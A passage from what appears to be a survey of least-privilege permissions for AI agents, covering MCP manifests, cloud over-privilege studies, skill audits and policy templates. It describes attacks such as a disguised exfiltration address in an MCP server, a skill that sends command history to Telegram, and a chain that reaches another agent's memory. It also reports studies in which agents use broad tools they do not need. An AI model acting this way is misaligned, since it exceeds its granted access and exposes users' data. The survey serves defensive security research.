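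Before a session starts, software combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested. It takes the highest sensitivity, the shortest session length, the strictest setting of each control and only the network zones that every tool permits, so adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. The software must check all the tools together rather than in pairs. For example, three tools that may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} have no zone in common, even though every pair does.

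Schneider and colleagues' software has two modes. Taint mode rejects any combination in which one tool handles Confidential or Restricted data and another sends data outside. Clearance mode, the stricter default, requires all the tools to have the same sensitivity level. When the researchers tested every pair and every group of three policies, clearance mode blocked 79.2% of the pairs and 95.5% of the triples, while taint mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%.

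The researchers acknowledge that the percentages mostly reflect how they assigned sensitivity levels in this catalogue. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed simply because the two policies had different levels. The count also gives every combination equal weight, although an agent's work may depend on a few of them. Schneider and colleagues did not test the catalogue on real tasks, so we can't tell from the block rates how many rejected combinations were dangerous and how many were useful.

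Some individual results suggest that the policies would severely limit what agents can do. The file-reading policy is Confidential and the shell-command policy is Restricted, so in clearance mode a coding agent cannot use both in one session. Neither mode lets it read files and search the web in the same session. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, so the shop's support agent, which looks up an order in a database and then emails the customer, would not be allowed to start.

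Schneider and colleagues defend strictness on the grounds that an organisation can notice a blocked workflow and correct the policy, but cannot take back leaked data. They also suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions with fewer tools. Their argument for strictness is reasonable for rare combinations. It is weaker for the support agent, since an employee who cannot get routine work done has a strong incentive to loosen the policy or turn the check off.

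The software also runs a stateful check during the session, tracking the data the agent has actually read. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices and then queries employees' salaries, which are Confidential and must stay inside the organisation. The software treats the session as Confidential from then on, so when the agent tries to upload a file to outside cloud storage, it blocks the upload and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues present three such scenarios as illustrations, not as a test of the check's accuracy.

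### Permission manifests for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design closer to a template with parameters. Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The paper defines 18 of these capabilities, drawing on the permission systems of Android and macOS. The capabilities in the manifest are general, so someone has to fill in the specific directory or web address before the server can use them.

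Suppose an agent is writing documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for fetching web pages. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing, and the web server's lists network access. At the first run, the user allows the file server to read the project's folder and write to its README file, and the web server to reach one documentation site. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops the run. A server's developer can fill in values that never change, such as the address of the only service the server contacts, but each time, users must approve values that change often, such as folders.

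AgentBound enforces the result by running each server inside a container, an isolated environment that can reach only the files and addresses the user has approved. Bühler and colleagues show how this would stop a malicious server that poses as a Google Maps tool. The server's code contains a second internet address, disguised as a list of character codes, and sends its requests there. If the user has approved only Google's address, the container blocks those requests. The average overhead is 0.6 milliseconds.

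Thousands of existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for some of them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and could use 296. For each server, one model read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and a stronger model merged these into one. The researchers did this twice, once with their own list of capabilities and once with Android's, for $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per merged manifest.

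They then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who responded judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes, and found that the list of capabilities covered everything their servers needed. About one manifest in five needed correcting, so the manifests are not reliable enough for an organisation to use without review, but they could still be useful as first drafts.

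The 80.9% figure may be somewhat too high. Developers who respond may differ from those who don't, and they are not neutral judges of their own software. Schneider and colleagues observe that tool developers usually have an incentive to prefer the most permissive policy under which their tool runs smoothly. A developer would soon notice a missing capability, because the server would stop working, but might not object to an unnecessary one.

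The figure also measures only whether the manifest lists the right kinds of access, not the values that users fill in later, which could cause much of the over-privilege. A manifest that correctly lists file reading offers little protection if the user approves the whole home folder instead of one project.

Even with the right values filled in, AgentBound controls which resources a server can reach, not what the server does with them. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent misuse within the permitted boundaries. A manifest for the shop's payment server would list network access, and the shop would fill in the payment company's address. The container would then allow both a €45 refund and a €9,000 refund, because both requests go to that address. The shop would still need a rule about the call's arguments, such as the one in its refund template, to tell them apart.

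## How often are permissions set wrongly?

Every wrong permission either allows a call that the task does not need or blocks one that it needs. The shop could make at least five kinds of mistake that lead to wrong permissions for its support agent.

| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | The agent may email any address, although it only ever writes to the customer who opened the ticket. | A planted instruction can send order details to a stranger. |
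| Too narrow | The refund limit is €40. | The agent cannot refund the €45 kettle. |
| Right rule, wrong resource | The ticket system fills in another customer with the same name. | The agent can refund the stranger's orders but not order 4471. |
| Conflicting rules | Head office allows refunds up to €100, and a branch forbids those over €50. | Progent's layers let an €80 refund through, while Cedar blocks it. |
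| Outdated | A manager raises the limit to €300 for Christmas returns and forgets to lower it. | The agent can still make €300 refunds in March. |

The shop will hear that its €40 refund limit is too low as soon as a customer returns a cracked kettle that cost more, but nobody complains that an email tool can write to strangers. An organisation that relies on complaints to find mistakes will therefore correct permissions that are too narrow and leave in place those that are too broad.

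Researchers have measured broad permissions in cloud software and excessive behaviour in agents. None of the studies below counts how often a policy blocks something the task needs.

### Permissions in 789 cloud applications

*Overprivilege Analysis of Security Policies in Serverless Cloud Applications* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on demand. An application might use one function to save a photo and another to delete it. The application's developer writes a policy listing the AWS operations the functions may perform.

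The researchers built PrivLess, a tool that estimates which permissions each function needs by reading the code without running it (static analysis).

1. PrivLess uses AWS's documentation and software libraries to work out which permission each request to AWS requires. Reading a stored file requires `s3:GetObject`, for example, while reading a particular version of it requires `s3:GetObjectVersion`.
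2. It starts where the function starts, follows the calls to other parts of the program, and collects the requests to AWS that it finds on the way.
3. It looks up the permission for each request, which gives a first estimate of what the function needs.
4. It adjusts the estimate using the developer's policy. It drops any permission that the developer never granted. It also adds back some granted permissions that the code does not visibly use, provided that the function uses the same AWS service, no other function in the application visibly uses the permission, and the permission would not let a function that only reads data start changing it.

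Any granted permission outside the final estimate counts as excess. PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The medians were nine permissions granted and one needed.

The averages are much higher and less informative because a minority of applications dominates them. The paper's results section gives means of 683.37 permissions granted and 2.40 needed, which roughly fit the totals reported there, while its introduction gives 418.75 and 1.55. In 184 applications, the developer had used a wildcard, a pattern that covers many operations at once, such as `s3:*` for every operation in AWS's file storage service. These applications held about 98% of all the permissions granted in the sample.

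Wildcards affect how many excess permissions an application has more than whether it has any. Applications with wildcards had 2,878 permissions on average, compared with 15 for the rest. Excess permissions were present in 59.2% of applications with wildcards and 44.1% of the others. One restaurant-ordering application gave each of its 11 functions all 47 permissions for CodeDeploy, a service for installing new versions of software. No function ever used them, because separate deployment software installs new versions.

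These counts cover operations but not the resources they apply to. A function that needs to read one database table but can read every table in the account is counted as having no excess permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted wildcards in resource names separately and found them in 630 of the 789 applications, including 354 with a wildcard that covers any resource. Some narrower wildcards are reasonable, such as one that covers only the application's own tables, but the 47.7% figure probably leaves out a good deal of over-privilege.

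### One policy for every function

In 699 of the applications, all functions shared a single policy. For example, a small task-list application in the sample has five functions, which create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in one table. Each function needs only one permission, but the shared policy contains six, so the developer made 30 grants where five would have been enough.

Five of the 25 excess grants are for `dynamodb:Query`, the only one of the six permissions that no function needs. The other 20 arise because every function also receives the permissions that the others need. An attacker who takes over the function that lists tasks can therefore delete them too. A standing policy for an agent has the same problem, because while working on one ticket the agent also holds the permissions needed for others.

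It is hard to say how much it helps to give each function its own policy. The paper's introduction reports that applications with function-level policies had 3.60 times the permissions they needed, and those with application-wide policies had 95.94 times. But the results section puts the share of removable permissions at 41.35% for function-level policies and 73.97% for application-wide ones, and an application with 95.94 times the permissions it needed could lose about 99% of them. Function-level policies did better on both measures, but only 52 applications relied on them alone, and their developers may have been more careful to begin with. Another 19 applications combined both kinds of policy and had the largest share of removable permissions, at 88.20%.

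The case studies also overstate the excess. For a photo application with 18 functions, Yeboah-Duako and Datta report 522 permissions granted and 22 needed, a possible reduction of 95.8%. They counted the shared policy's 29 permissions once for each function, but counted the needed permissions once for the whole application. Counting both once per application gives 29 granted and 22 needed, a reduction of 24%. If the researchers calculated the totals for the whole sample in the same way, those are also too high. The seven excess permissions are all for an image-recognition service that the application's code never calls, perhaps because the developer never built a planned feature, or removed a feature but not its permissions.

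### Can code show what a program needs?

Static analysis can miss requests that a program builds while it runs. In the photo application, a framework passes the login code its connection to AWS at run time, so PrivLess could not identify which functions make the login requests. The result was unaffected only because the developer had granted no permissions for those requests.

An application may need permissions that its code never uses. In a social-network application, PrivLess classed two permissions for X-Ray, AWS's tracing service, as excess because no code used them. But Lambda itself can use these permissions to record how a function runs, so removing them might stop the tracing. Static analysis can also overestimate the permissions an application needs, because it counts requests in code that never runs in practice.

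The fourth step is meant to compensate for missed requests, but it involves guesswork. In a code-sharing application, PrivLess added back the permission to query a database despite finding no code that used it. In the task-list application, it treated the same permission as excess.

PrivLess cannot find permissions that are too narrow, because Yeboah-Duako and Datta assume that the developer's policy works. If the code seems to need a permission that the policy lacks, they treat this as an error in PrivLess's estimate, and PrivLess drops the permission.

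The sample may not represent companies' own systems either. The researchers took projects from GitHub with at least ten stars, including demonstrations and starter projects. A developer has little reason to tighten the policy of a demonstration.

### Harm from excessive grants

Many of the excess permissions would be useful to an attacker. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 93 of the 789 applications had permissions that could help an attacker gain further permissions, but only 19 applications needed any of that kind. (The paper gives the share as 18.8%, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%.) Twelve applications could switch off logs or delete alarms, but none of them needed to. These figures describe what an attacker could do after breaking in, not how often this has happened.

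The researchers cite the breach of the American bank Capital One as a real case. In their account, which relies on a later academic analysis, wildcards in resource names exposed more than 700 storage areas and sensitive customer data. The attacker first had to find a way in, but how much they could then reach depended on how broad the permissions were.

Cloud providers can also set permissions wrongly. In December 2021, AWS updated a ready-made policy for its support service and accidentally gave the service permission to read customers' stored files. The service was supposed to see only descriptions of those files. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite AWS's bulletin for this error but report no misuse of the permission. Customers who reuse a policy that someone else maintains can therefore end up granting too much access without changing anything themselves.

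### Sensitive operations in MCP servers

The tools that AI agents use often run with even fewer restrictions than in those two cases, neither of which involved an agent. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* that MCP servers typically run directly on the user's computer with little or no isolation. Such a server can read files, start programs and contact the internet, whatever its purpose.

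Li and colleagues searched the source code of 2,562 MCP applications for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438, system operations such as starting another program in 1,237, file operations in 613, and low-level memory operations in 25.

These numbers measure what the servers use, not whether they have more privileges than they need. A weather server, for example, has to use the network. Li and colleagues' conclusion that MCP applications often run with excessive privileges is plausible, but a count of sensitive operations cannot establish it.

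The search found no file operations in 1,949 servers, about 76% of the total. These servers are better evidence of unneeded file access, because any of them that runs without isolation can still read the user's files. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some servers may open files through third-party libraries, which the search skipped.

The paper also claims that less popular servers are riskier, but its evidence appears to show only that most servers have few GitHub stars. It attributes 1,837 "API calls" to servers with at most ten stars, far more than to any other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers studied, so they seem to count servers rather than calls. System operations are actually less common in the least popular servers, appearing in 45% of those with up to ten stars and 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000.

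### Skills that do more than the user asked

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs so an agent can do a particular kind of job. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a skill called `deep-work`, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. It also instructs the agent to do things that a user asking for last week's chart doesn't need: send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and collect and send out details of the user's computer, network settings and command history.

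Wu and colleagues define over-privilege separately for each request. For an action *a* and a user's request *p*,

over-privileged(a, p) = sensitive(a) and (not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)).

This is slightly wider than the definition G \ N because it includes actions that the task needs but the request does not authorise.

SkillScope, their tool, first looks for actions that don't seem to fit a skill's stated purpose. It then has a language model write requests that should lead the agent to take such an action. For each request, it runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as published and once with the action removed or disabled. A language model compares the two runs and judges whether the second still does what the user asked. This tests whether the action is needed more directly than reading code does, though it depends on the model's judgement. In a trial on 200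 skills that people had labelled by hand, SkillScope identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the other 100.

Among 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, SkillScope confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, or 9.6%. Manual checks of 300 of these supported about 94% of the findings. The 9.6% includes skills from malicious publishers as well as careless ones, so it is not a rate of honest mistakes. Wu and colleagues also observed over-privileged actions in 7,033 of 16,743 test requests (42%), but this is not a rate for everyday use because the requests were designed to reach suspicious actions.

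The excess came from written instructions in 5,541 skills and from code in 1,498, with some overlap. A tool like PrivLess, which only reads code, would have missed most of it.

The researchers then tried to repair the over-privileged skills. When they removed the flagged actions, the agent completed only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they instead made each action conditional on the user's request, the agent completed all 249, and the number of over-privileged actions in their tests fell from 472 to 54. A rule that always allows or always blocks sending a report to Telegram would be wrong for some requests, because the agent needs to send it when the user asks to share a chart but not when the user only wants to see one.

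The conditions are instructions to the agent, and no monitor enforces them. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining 54 cases to the agent overlooking a condition among the skill's other instructions.

### Do agents use powers they don't need?

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with broad permissions still choose the narrowest tool that does the job. They ran eleven language models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with limited powers and three with broader ones, and any of them could complete it. In the shop, this would be like letting the agent look up order 4471 with either `search_orders` or a tool that exports the whole customer database.

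The researchers made the limited tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, and it failed the test if it used a broad tool before trying all three limited ones.

Six of the models failed on more than 30% of the tasks, and the worst, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, failed on 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed on fewer than 10%. Newer models have since been released, so these rates are a poor guide to today's best agents, but the circumstances of the failures are still informative. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

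Yang and colleagues' test is strict here, because many people would try an administrator's tool after two others had failed, and might call it persistence. But if the support agent did the same, it could export the customer database because `search_orders` was down for a minute.

Instructions to prefer limited tools reduced the unnecessary use of broad ones, but less so once errors began. General safety training was no more reliable. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with AgentAlign, a method for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. The model's refusals on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%. Even that is high for an agent that handles money. The shop could avoid the risk entirely by not giving the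 agent the export tool.

### From cloud functions to agents

Some of the cloud findings apply directly to agents, because many of their tools run in the cloud. If `search_orders` is a Lambda function, the agent's policy controls which searches reach it, while the function's AWS policy controls what it can do to the database. An attacker who compromises the function can do whatever the AWS policy allows, even if the shop has restricted the agent carefully.

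These numbers do not apply to the agent's own permissions. A Lambda function runs the same code on every request, so we can say that it needs one permission. The permissions the support agent needs change with each ticket, so any median would depend on which tickets the researchers chose. Li and colleagues likewise find that it is difficult to set boundaries for MCP applications in advance.

Counting permissions as PrivLess does would also be misleading for agents. AWS has hundreds of services, each with its own operations, so a careless developer can grant thousands of permissions. The support agent has only four tools, and a count wouldn't measure how much each one can do. Agents could therefore seem to have tighter permissions than cloud applications when their permissions were just as loose.

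The causes of over-privilege in cloud applications seem more likely to apply to agents than the rates do. Developers of cloud applications share one policy among functions with different needs, use wildcards to save time and leave permissions in place for features they have dropped. Agent developers can do the same, and they may also grant too much because they often cannot know what the next request will require. Excess permissions may also be more dangerous with an agent, which may try one as soon as its usual tool stops working, whereas a Lambda function will not start using one unless someone changes its code or breaks in.

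## Do reusable templates reduce permission errors?

A template can make some common mistakes impossible. If it has a blank for the name of one database table and rejects wildcards, a developer cannot use it to give the agent access to every table in the account. But templates also introduce new mistakes, and a single fault in a template can spread to hundreds of agents.

No published experiment seems to compare templates with hand-written permissions for AI agents, so any answer has to rely on reasoning and on evidence from cloud software and containers. That evidence suggests that a shared policy helps when its defaults are strict, but people who publish policies for a wide audience often choose loose defaults.

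### Arguments for templates, and how they fail

With a template, an expert only has to write the hard part of a rule once. In the refund rule, the hard part is the ownership condition. A kitchenware manager might not know to avoid relying on the model for the customer's name, as a security engineer at head office would. If the template includes the condition, the manager doesn't have to think about it.

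But the engineer knows less than the managers about what each team does, and has to write a template that works for all of them. If the engineer drops the ownership condition to suit the gift team, the kitchenware agent can also refund strangers' orders. A kitchenware manager writing a rule for only that team might have done better.

Templates also leave people fewer choices. The manager picks two amounts instead of writing a dozen lines of conditions. She can still enter the wrong amount or start from the wrong template. If the shop has one template for refunds and another that also lets the agent send replacement goods, a manager who is unsure may pick the broader one because it is certain to work. Someone who reviews only the templates will see neither mistake. *KubeFence* (2025), which describes a tool that derives security rules from Kubernetes templates, points out that users can override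 a template's default values, so the template alone does not determine what they deploy.

Templates also reduce review time. If a careful review takes an hour, reviewing 200 hand-written policies takes 200 hours. An organisation could instead spend 20 hours reviewing one template and five minutes reviewing each team's values, for a total of under 37 hours. However, every team may assume that someone else has done the checking.

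Finally, a correction to the template reaches every linked policy at once, but so does a new fault, and neither reaches copies.

### A model of the errors

A simple model shows how these effects trade off. If an organisation writes a separate policy by hand for each of N deployments, and each policy is wrong with probability p, the expected number of wrong policies is Np.

Now suppose the organisation uses one template for all of them. The template is faulty with probability q, in which case every deployment is wrong. If the template is sound, each team still fills it in wrongly with probability r. The expected number of wrong policies is

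N(q + (1 − q)r).

Take N = 200, p = 0.20, q = 0.05 and r = 0.04. These inputs are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for agents. They give

- hand-written policies: 200 × 0.20 = 40 wrong
- template: 200 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 17.6 wrong.

The template more than halves the expected number of errors, to 17.6, but 10 of those come from the 5% chance that the template is flawed and all 200 policies are wrong. If the template is sound, about eight policies are wrong. If hand-written policies fail independently, the number of wrong ones will nearly always be between 25 and 55. An organisation that could cope with 40 scattered mistakes but not with 200 identical ones might reasonably prefer to write its policies by hand.

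With these values of p and q, the template keeps its lower average until teams fill it in wrongly about 16% of the time, four times the assumed rate. Choosing the wrong template adds another way to fail. If that happens with probability w = 0.03, the expected number of errors becomes

N(1 − (1 − q)(1 − w)(1 − r)) ≈ 23.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a faulty template. A template that serves 200 different deployments will almost certainly allow most of them some call they don't need. If any unneeded access counts as a fault, q is close to 1 and the template comes out worse, but if only dangerous access counts, q could be small. The model also weights all errors equally, although a template that exposes one unneeded column of a table does less harm than a hand-written policy that exposes the whole database.

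Sharing a template can shorten the time an error lasts, because more teams can notice it. Suppose each team has a 1% chance per month of noticing a fault in its own policy. A mistake in one hand-written policy then lasts 100 months on average. If 200 teams share a faulty template, the chance that at least one of them notices in the first month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sharing mostly helps with rules that are too narrow, since those are the ones people complain about.

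### Faults in published Helm charts

A direct test would have two groups of administrators configure the same agents, one group with templates and one without, and count the calls each policy wrongly allows or blocks. Without such a test, Helm charts are the nearest thing to a large public sample of templates. Helm is a tool for installing applications on Kubernetes. A chart contains templates for an application's configuration files and default values that an administrator can keep or replace.

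*Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) looked for mistakes in the network settings of 287 charts from six organisations. The researchers analysed each chart's files, installed the application in an empty Kubernetes system, and compared the ports it opened with those the chart declared. (A port is a numbered entry point through which other programs connect.) They found 634 mistakes, and 259 of the charts (90%) had at least one.

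The most common mistake, found in 241 charts, was the lack of an active network policy. Without one, any program in the same Kubernetes system can connect to the application. For example, Concourse, a program for building and testing software, opens ports for sending commands to its workers. Only its main component should use these ports, but by default Kubernetes lets other programs in the system reach them. The researchers used them to start containers of their choice and edit running jobs.

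Charts written for sharing had more mistakes than charts organisations maintain for their own software. All 209 shared charts had at least one mistake, compared with 18 of the 46 internal ones (39%). The paper's text gives averages of 3.35 and 1.11 mistakes per chart, while the counts in its results table work out at 2.3 and 0.7. Either way, the shared charts had about three times as many. Bufalino and colleagues think this is because people share charts to attract users, so they prioritise supporting many features over setting strict defaults.

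Much of the gap comes from missing network policies. If those are excluded, the averages are about 1.4 and 0.7. Lack of expertise was not always the reason they were missing. The paper's counts imply that at least 46 charts from Bitnami, the largest publisher in the sample, included a network policy that was off by default.

Some chart creators told the researchers that users should write their own network policies, because these are "so specific to each user". They also said that nobody should base such policies on the ports a chart declares, but organisations that install other people's charts were doing so. Shared review fails here because each side relies on the other to get the settings right.

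The sample contains no hand-written configuration, so the 90% figure does not show that templates are worse. An administrator starting from an empty file could forget the network policy just as easily. Some of the mistakes are also harmless. For example, Wikimedia deliberately leaves certain ports undeclared, and its software generates network policies that allow only the declared ones.

Forgetting a rule, the most common mistake, may also matter less for agents. Kubernetes allows all connections unless a policy restricts them, so a forgotten rule leaves the application open. Progent denies tool calls by default, so an allow rule missing from a template would stop the agent from doing its job.

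*Insecure Defaults Remain a Threat for Kubernetes*, an undated trade article from Cloud Native Now, describes a more favourable report, which found few violations in charts from popular publishers, including Bitnami. But the report checked the charts against the CIS benchmarks, a set of security guidelines, and Bufalino and colleagues note that only two recommendations in the Kubernetes benchmark concern network policies. The two results are therefore compatible. Even in this report, insecure defaults caused 47.9% of the violations.

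There is less evidence on other infrastructure templates. *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (Minna, Massacci and Tuma, 2024) cites work by Rahman and colleagues, who searched 1,726 infrastructure scripts for seven kinds of weak code and separately found 9,175 hard-coded passwords in such scripts. A hard-coded password should have been left blank for each user to fill in, because everyone who reuses the script unchanged gets the same password. We cannot tell from these counts whether reuse prevents more mistakes than it spreads.

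Corrections don't always reach users through charts either. *Why Not Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Helm Charts?* (2023) covers 11,035 charts affected by at least 13,095 different known vulnerabilities. Most of these vulnerabilities had a fix that had not reached the chart. They were software flaws, not permission errors, but a corrected permission template would have the same problem if somebody had to update each chart by hand.

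### Unsafe defaults in agent software

Attackers have already exploited at least one faulty template for AI software. Microsoft (2026) found that the official Helm chart for Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines, put the application on the public internet without a login. Visitors could run shell commands with almost full control of the Kubernetes cluster. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI's developers turned authentication on by default.

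Microsoft also examined kagent, a framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes. Its chart installs several ready-made agents, including one that helps manage the system, and requires no login by default. The chart doesn't expose kagent to the internet, but if an administrator does, any visitor can ask that agent to start programs with high privileges. An outside attack of this kind therefore requires mistakes by both the chart's author and the administrator.

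These cases don't show how common such faults are. In *The Risk of Default Configuration*, Katchinskiy and Weizman (2025) of Microsoft tried to find out by searching GitHub for configuration files with signs of risky settings and installing the most popular applications. Most had at least basic password protection, but a small group had no login or came with a preset user name and password. The researchers gave no counts. Their search terms favoured risky applications, so the average chart is probably safer than their sample.

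Default cloud roles are closer to agent permissions, because they list what a program may do. When customers first use certain AWS services, AWS creates or recommends a role for the service to run under. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) reports that the default roles for SageMaker (machine learning), Glue and EMR (both data processing) gave access to all or nearly all the files in a customer's account.

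Aqua's researchers demonstrated an attack using a malicious AI model. Anyone can publish such a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When a user loaded the model into SageMaker, code packaged with it ran under the default role and planted a backdoor in every storage area in the account that held Glue's scripts. The role included permission to change those scripts, which SageMaker didn't need.

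AWS responded by narrowing the roles. The new SageMaker role covers the storage areas that the setup process creates, and the EMR role covers the one the customer configures during setup. In effect, AWS replaced a preset with a template and had the setup process specify the storage areas. This is some evidence that parameters are useful, since the service could be just as convenient without access to everything.

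The correction did not automatically change existing roles. AWS emailed affected customers and asked them to narrow those roles' permissions themselves. Aqua also found the same full-access policy in the source code of Ray, a popular open-source framework for spreading computing work across machines. It had received no response from Ray's developers before publishing.

The documentation for another AWS service, Lightsail, had told users to attach the full-access policy themselves. Everyone who wrote a policy by hand from those instructions made the same mistake. The error model assumes that hand-written policies fail independently, so it understates the risk of widespread failure when people copy from the same source. The same could happen if many developers asked the same language model for a policy.

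The closest case to agent templates is the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. One command sets up the agent, a memory for its conversations, a place to store its software and a role. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the role's permissions covered resources across the whole account.

If the shop had used the toolkit for both its support agent and a payroll agent, an attacker who took over the support agent could have reached the payroll agent.

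1. The support agent's role lets the attacker download the payroll agent's software.
2. A file in the software contains the identifier of the payroll agent's memory.
3. With that identifier, the attacker can read the payroll agent's conversations or plant false information in its memory.

The role also let one agent start any other agent, including those with greater privileges. Monitoring the support agent's tool calls would not necessarily stop any of this, because code that an attacker runs under the role can contact AWS directly. The toolkit itself creates the agent's memory, so it could presumably have used that memory's name instead of a wildcard.

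AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. That leaves whoever moves an agent from testing into service to replace the roles. People often leave a working default alone, but Unit 42 gives no figures for how many organisations kept them.

Microsoft, Aqua and Palo Alto Networks sell products that detect such problems and promote those products alongside these findings, so they have an interest in publishing alarming cases and little reason to list defaults that were fine. AWS and Mage AI changed their defaults or documentation in response, which supports the basic facts independently. But we can't infer from a collection of bad templates how often templates are bad, or whether the same users would have written anything better.

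### Docker's default restrictions

The best measurements of a shared policy's benefits come from containers. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use the kernel through system calls, much as an agent acts through tool calls. Docker, a widely used container system, applies the same default restrictions to every container unless the user changes them. One restriction is a seccomp profile, which lists the system calls a container may make. Another limits each container to 14 capabilities, the administrative powers into which Linux divides full control of the system. Linux had 38 capabilities at the time of the study below.

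In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues took 88 attack programs that worked on ordinary Linux and ran them again under Docker's default settings. One attack appears in two rows of the table because it had two effects.

| Aim of the attack | Worked on ordinary Linux | Worked under Docker's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Gain an administrator's powers | 37 | 4 |
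| Crash or overload a system | 15 | 11 |
| Steal information | 6 | 5 |
| Control a program remotely | 31 | 31 |

The defaults stopped most attacks that needed powers an ordinary container never uses. They did almost nothing to stop attacks that used ordinary requests to target programs inside the container, because the container had to accept such requests to do its job. Similarly, a refund template does almost nothing to stop a customer from getting a refund by lying about a cracked kettle.

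When Lin and colleagues gave containers one more capability, for managing network settings, the kernel's security mechanisms blocked 68% of administrator attacks, down from 86%. Successful attacks of this kind would rise from four to 11. The researchers note that containers sometimes need this capability, so a user could weaken the default considerably for a good reason.

The study is old, and most of its attacks date from 2016 and 2017. It compares Docker's defaults with ordinary Linux, not with restrictions written by hand for each container, so it shows only that a shared policy can be much better than none.

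A policy made for one container can be much stricter than Docker's default seccomp profile. Docker says the default disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls and is "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The profile remains permissive, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counted 361 system calls that a May 2026 version allows unconditionally.

*Confine* describes a tool that analyses a container's code to find which system calls it could need, then blocks the rest. According to *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of container security, the tool disabled more than 145 system calls in tests on 150 container images and neutralised 51 known kernel vulnerabilities. It blocked over three times as many calls as Docker's default policy does. The difference gives some idea of how much less protection a policy provides when it has to suit everyone.

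Even these tailored lists miss attacks that use only permitted calls. The same survey describes a filter that examines sequences of system calls and could stop 60–86% of the attacks that Confine's profiles let through. The equivalent for agents would be a stateful policy.

Confine can tailor its policies because a container's code is fixed before it runs, whereas the permissions an agent needs change with each request. Tailored policies are therefore harder to produce for agents, which may make a shared template a better option for them than for containers.

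On the other hand, Docker's default works because very different programs leave many of the same system calls unused. Agents have no such common set of calls. A hospital's agent would have no use for the shop's `issue_refund`, so a single default could not cover both. The comparison fits coding agents best, since most of them work with files and a shell.

### A shared ceiling over local policies

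An organisation does not have to choose between one policy for everyone and a separate policy for each agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving each agent a role with only the permissions its tasks require, and setting a permission boundary on every role. The boundary is a ceiling that the role cannot exceed, even if somebody later edits its policy. If a team's policy allows the calls A(P) and the boundary allows B, the agent can make only the calls in

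A(P) ∩ B.

An agent can make an unneeded call only if both the team's policy and the boundary allow it. Suppose the kitchenware team mistakenly gives its agent permission to delete order records. The agent still can't delete them if head office left deletion out of the boundary. But the agent is also more likely to lack a permission it needs, because it loses that permission if either policy leaves it out.

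AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access error without checking whether it should have made the request. A permissions boundary limits the access these changes can grant. Administrators can also attach a boundary to old roles that nobody has corrected, limiting their access without rewriting them. AWS gives no measurements of how well boundaries work.

A boundary shared by many agents has the same weakness as a broad template, because it must permit everything that any of them needs. If the support agent and the payroll agent each need their own memory, a shared boundary must allow access to both memories, unless it has some way, such as a tag, to tell which memory belongs to which agent. Without that distinction, the boundary would not have fixed the flaw that Unit 42 found.

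## Which agent actions cannot be listed in advance?

A template or boundary has to describe the permitted calls before the agent starts work. The shop can do this for its support agent, but for a more general assistant, the right call may depend on what the user asks for, data the agent has yet to read, instructions in a document, earlier calls, or what a piece of text means. A policy that handles one of these dependencies may not handle the others. Tools that run programs need separate treatment because a single permitted call can do almost anything.

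### Five difficulties

The same tool call can be right for one task and wrong for another. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an assistant that can read a user's inbox and send money. If the user asks it to refund the person who sent money last week, it has to call `send_money`. If the user only asks for a summary of the inbox, the same call is theft. A standing policy has to treat the call the same way in both cases.

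Even a single request may not settle which calls are needed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from a set of records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Both plans produce the report, but they need different permissions. The task therefore has no single set N of required calls, and somebody has to choose a plan before anyone can say what the least privilege is.

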